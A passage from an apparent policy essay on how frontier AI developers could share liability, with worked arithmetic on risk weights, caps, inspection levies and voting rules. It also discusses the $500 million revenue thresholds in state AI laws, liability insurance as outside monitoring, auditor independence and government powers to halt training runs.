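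**Risk weights.** Weighting each member's share by its risk gives members a reason to be careful, but somebody has to score the risk. Suppose the firms in the earlier example, with shares of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, together pay $1 billion a year into a fund. If the dominant firm persuades the scorers to double the smallest firm's weight, the smallest firm's charge rises from $50 million to $95 million and the dominant firm saves $24 million. If it persuades them to halve its own weight, it saves $167 million. A dominant firm has more to gain from getting its own score lowered than from getting a small rival's score raised.

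In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) suggests basing insurance premiums on things an outsider can check, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely a developer deploys its models. Insurers would charge more where the evidence was unclear. Setting liability shares the same way would give secretive developers a reason to disclose more, but it could also penalise a careful start-up that can't afford the paperwork.

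**Caps.** A cap protects the dominant member from paying for everyone, but it can also end monitoring, so it makes sense only if someone else monitors. Suppose the group caps shares at 30% and the other four members make up the difference, raising their shares to 28%, 21%, 14% and 7%. The dominant firm's gain from watching the second-largest falls from $62.5 million to $41.7 million, and it gains even less from watching the others. If each inspection costs $45 million, it stops watching anyone. Nobody starts watching the dominant firm either, because if it fails, the other four still divide the loss in the same proportions as before. The second-largest firm's gain from watching it therefore stays at $40 million, which is less than an inspection costs.

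**Advance charges.** If the group collects money before a disaster, the member that later fails will have contributed, and New York's experience suggests that other members may be less likely to leave. But the group must then decide what to charge a newcomer. Suppose the five firms have built up $10 billion over ten years. A newcomer with a 5% share would owe $500 million on its first day if it had to match what a member of that size has already paid, or about $50 million if it paid only the annual charge. Existing members could easily use the joining fee to keep competitors out, so a regulator should set it. The $10 billion fund would also cover only a tenth of a $100 billion loss.

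A guarantor with $2 billion can't pay a $10 billion bill, so a group may ask it for collateral (a deposit or a bank's guarantee), as the nuclear operators' insurer does. Collateral protects the other members if the guarantor becomes insolvent, but it does less to deter the laggard that gained 10 from a gamble with a 2% chance of disaster. That laggard would need 500 at risk before its expected loss matched its gain. It owned only 10, and few lenders would put up the other 490. A strict collateral rule is therefore close to a ban on poor members, which may be reasonable when a poor developer is about to train a very dangerous model but would be excessive for most start-ups.

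A levy on all five firms could fund a common inspector. Inspecting them all costs $225 million. If they pay in proportion to their shares, the dominant firm pays $112.5 million, compared with the $180 million it spent when it alone monitored the other four. Every firm saves more than twice what it pays. The levy solves the volunteer's dilemma and spares small firms the fixed cost that would drive them out. However, the inspector would get half its budget from one company and would find it hard to ignore a threat to withhold that money. Members of the nuclear institute also fund their own inspector, so this kind of dependence need not make inspection ineffective. The law could make payment compulsory and fix the budget several years ahead.

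**A designated monitor.** Reimbursing one member for monitoring, or giving it better terms, also stops everyone from waiting for someone else to do it. Giving one borrower better terms worked well in the Dutch laboratory experiment, but the students there weren't competing for the same customers. A developer assigned to inspect its rivals would have the same conflict of interest as the vice president in the *Hydrolevel* case. Full reimbursement would also give it no reason to keep its monitoring costs down.

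A group could copy Carli and Uras's design and reward the monitor only if the firms it inspects stay safe and in business. But if the monitor could win $1 billion of profitable business by delaying a rival's model, the reward would have to be about that large.

If votes are proportional to payments, the dominant firm can block any proposal on its own and pass one with a single ally. If each firm has one vote, the three smallest can outvote the other two while paying only 30% of the cost. They might choose overly elaborate inspections because the other two pay for most of them, or weak standards because the other two would bear most of the losses.

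A group could require both a majority of members and a majority of shares to change its standards. That still gives the dominant firm a veto, so that firm shouldn't vote on its own inspection. The other four would then hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the votes by share, and none could decide alone. Only liable members should vote, because otherwise companies could recruit extra voters, as the steel-pipe makers did.

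### The $500 million line

The state laws on frontier AI exempt small firms from their heaviest duties. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 sets the same revenue threshold for large developers, and Illinois has a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are fairly cheap for a company with that much revenue.

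The threshold would matter more if it determined who paid for a $45 million inspection. A firm that keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue would need another $225 million of revenue to recover the cost, so it might prefer to stop growing at $499 million. A gradual charge would avoid this. If firms paid 10% of their revenue above $500 million, up to the full cost, a firm with $600 million would pay $10 million, and one with $950 million would pay all $45 million.

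Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. In late 2024, xAI was far below the $500 million line but already operated one of the world's largest AI data centres. A threshold based on computing power would have covered it, but such thresholds go out of date. Ball warns that a fixed one eventually covers small firms that can't afford to comply. He also expected a given capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold may miss dangerous models while covering more and more ordinary ones. Ball would regulate companies as a whole rather than individual models.

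A mutual liability group could exempt small firms from payment based on their revenue but choose whom to inspect based on the danger of their systems, with the levy covering the cost of inspections. This would answer Sacks's objection about fixed costs without ignoring the danger from small models. Google and Anthropic would then pay for inspections of start-ups that hope to replace them, so the start-ups would need some protection for their trade secrets.

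### Putting an insurer's money at risk

Weil would solve the problem of control by requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers, which don't compete with them, would monitor them. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose money on claims, and one that overestimated it would lose the customer. Insurers could refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a fault, and could reassess the risk when the developer began a new frontier training run or decided to publish a model's weights. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, neither of which requires it to judge AI models.

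Weil has good precedents. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Car insurers still fund an institute that tests how safe cars are, including for pedestrians.

But an insurer cares only about losses up to its policy limit. Suppose it has sold a developer $2 billion of cover, and a $45 million inspection would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save the insurer only $2 million a year. The inspection would be worth buying if it also cut the yearly chance of an ordinary $1 billion claim by five percentage points, which would save another $50 million a year.

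Weil admits that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. He relies partly on the overlap between the causes of smaller and extreme harms, since the weak safeguards and failed containment behind the Hugging Face breach could also lead to something much worse. He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. For larger losses, he suggests shared residual liability or government cover. His insurance scheme could work alongside a mutual liability group, because the insurers' disclosures would give members some of the evidence they would struggle to collect themselves.

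Insurance can also raise rivals' costs. At the 6–10% a year that insurers quoted to Trout, the premium for $300 million of cover would be $18–30 million. Anthropic earns that in two or three hours, but it would take most or all of the profit of the small developers in the first example. Weil thinks that a developer that can't afford its premium should slow down or change direction. That is reasonable if the premium reflects the developer's own risk, but not if the law demands the same cover from everyone. Weil would vary the minimum cover with the circumstances.

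### Who would inspect the dominant member?

The dominant firm should not choose its own inspector. Weil likens auditors chosen and paid by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. Several current plans have this weakness. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five certifying bodies. In theory the government could revoke a lenient auditor's licence, but Weil doubts it could spot one, because it turned to private auditors for expertise it lacked.

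Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired their own auditors to measure pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to instead assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. In AI, a levy could supply the central fund. Random assignment would be harder, because far fewer people can inspect a frontier developer than can measure factory pollution.

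Small members could also have the right to call for an extra inspection. If any two could do so at the levy's expense, the two smallest firms would pay $6.75 million towards a $45 million inspection of the dominant firm. They could afford to use the right at that price but might also abuse it, so the group would have to limit how often they could ask.

An inspector must also be able to act on what it finds. Smaller members can hardly expel a firm that covers half their losses, and a private inspector may not survive a dispute with it. This is the strongest reason to involve the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster than a new market of private assessors. But it criticises a framework in which the Commerce Department's centre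 must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. Under that framework, a developer may release its model if the centre misses its deadline, so an understaffed centre would rarely delay a release.

Amodei's plan would give an agency the power to stop a training run. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories in November 2026. Either power could restrain a dominant developer, but that developer would also lobby to have the power used on others. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Small developers would need that protection at least as much as Anthropic, since they are less able to afford a court fight over a shutdown.
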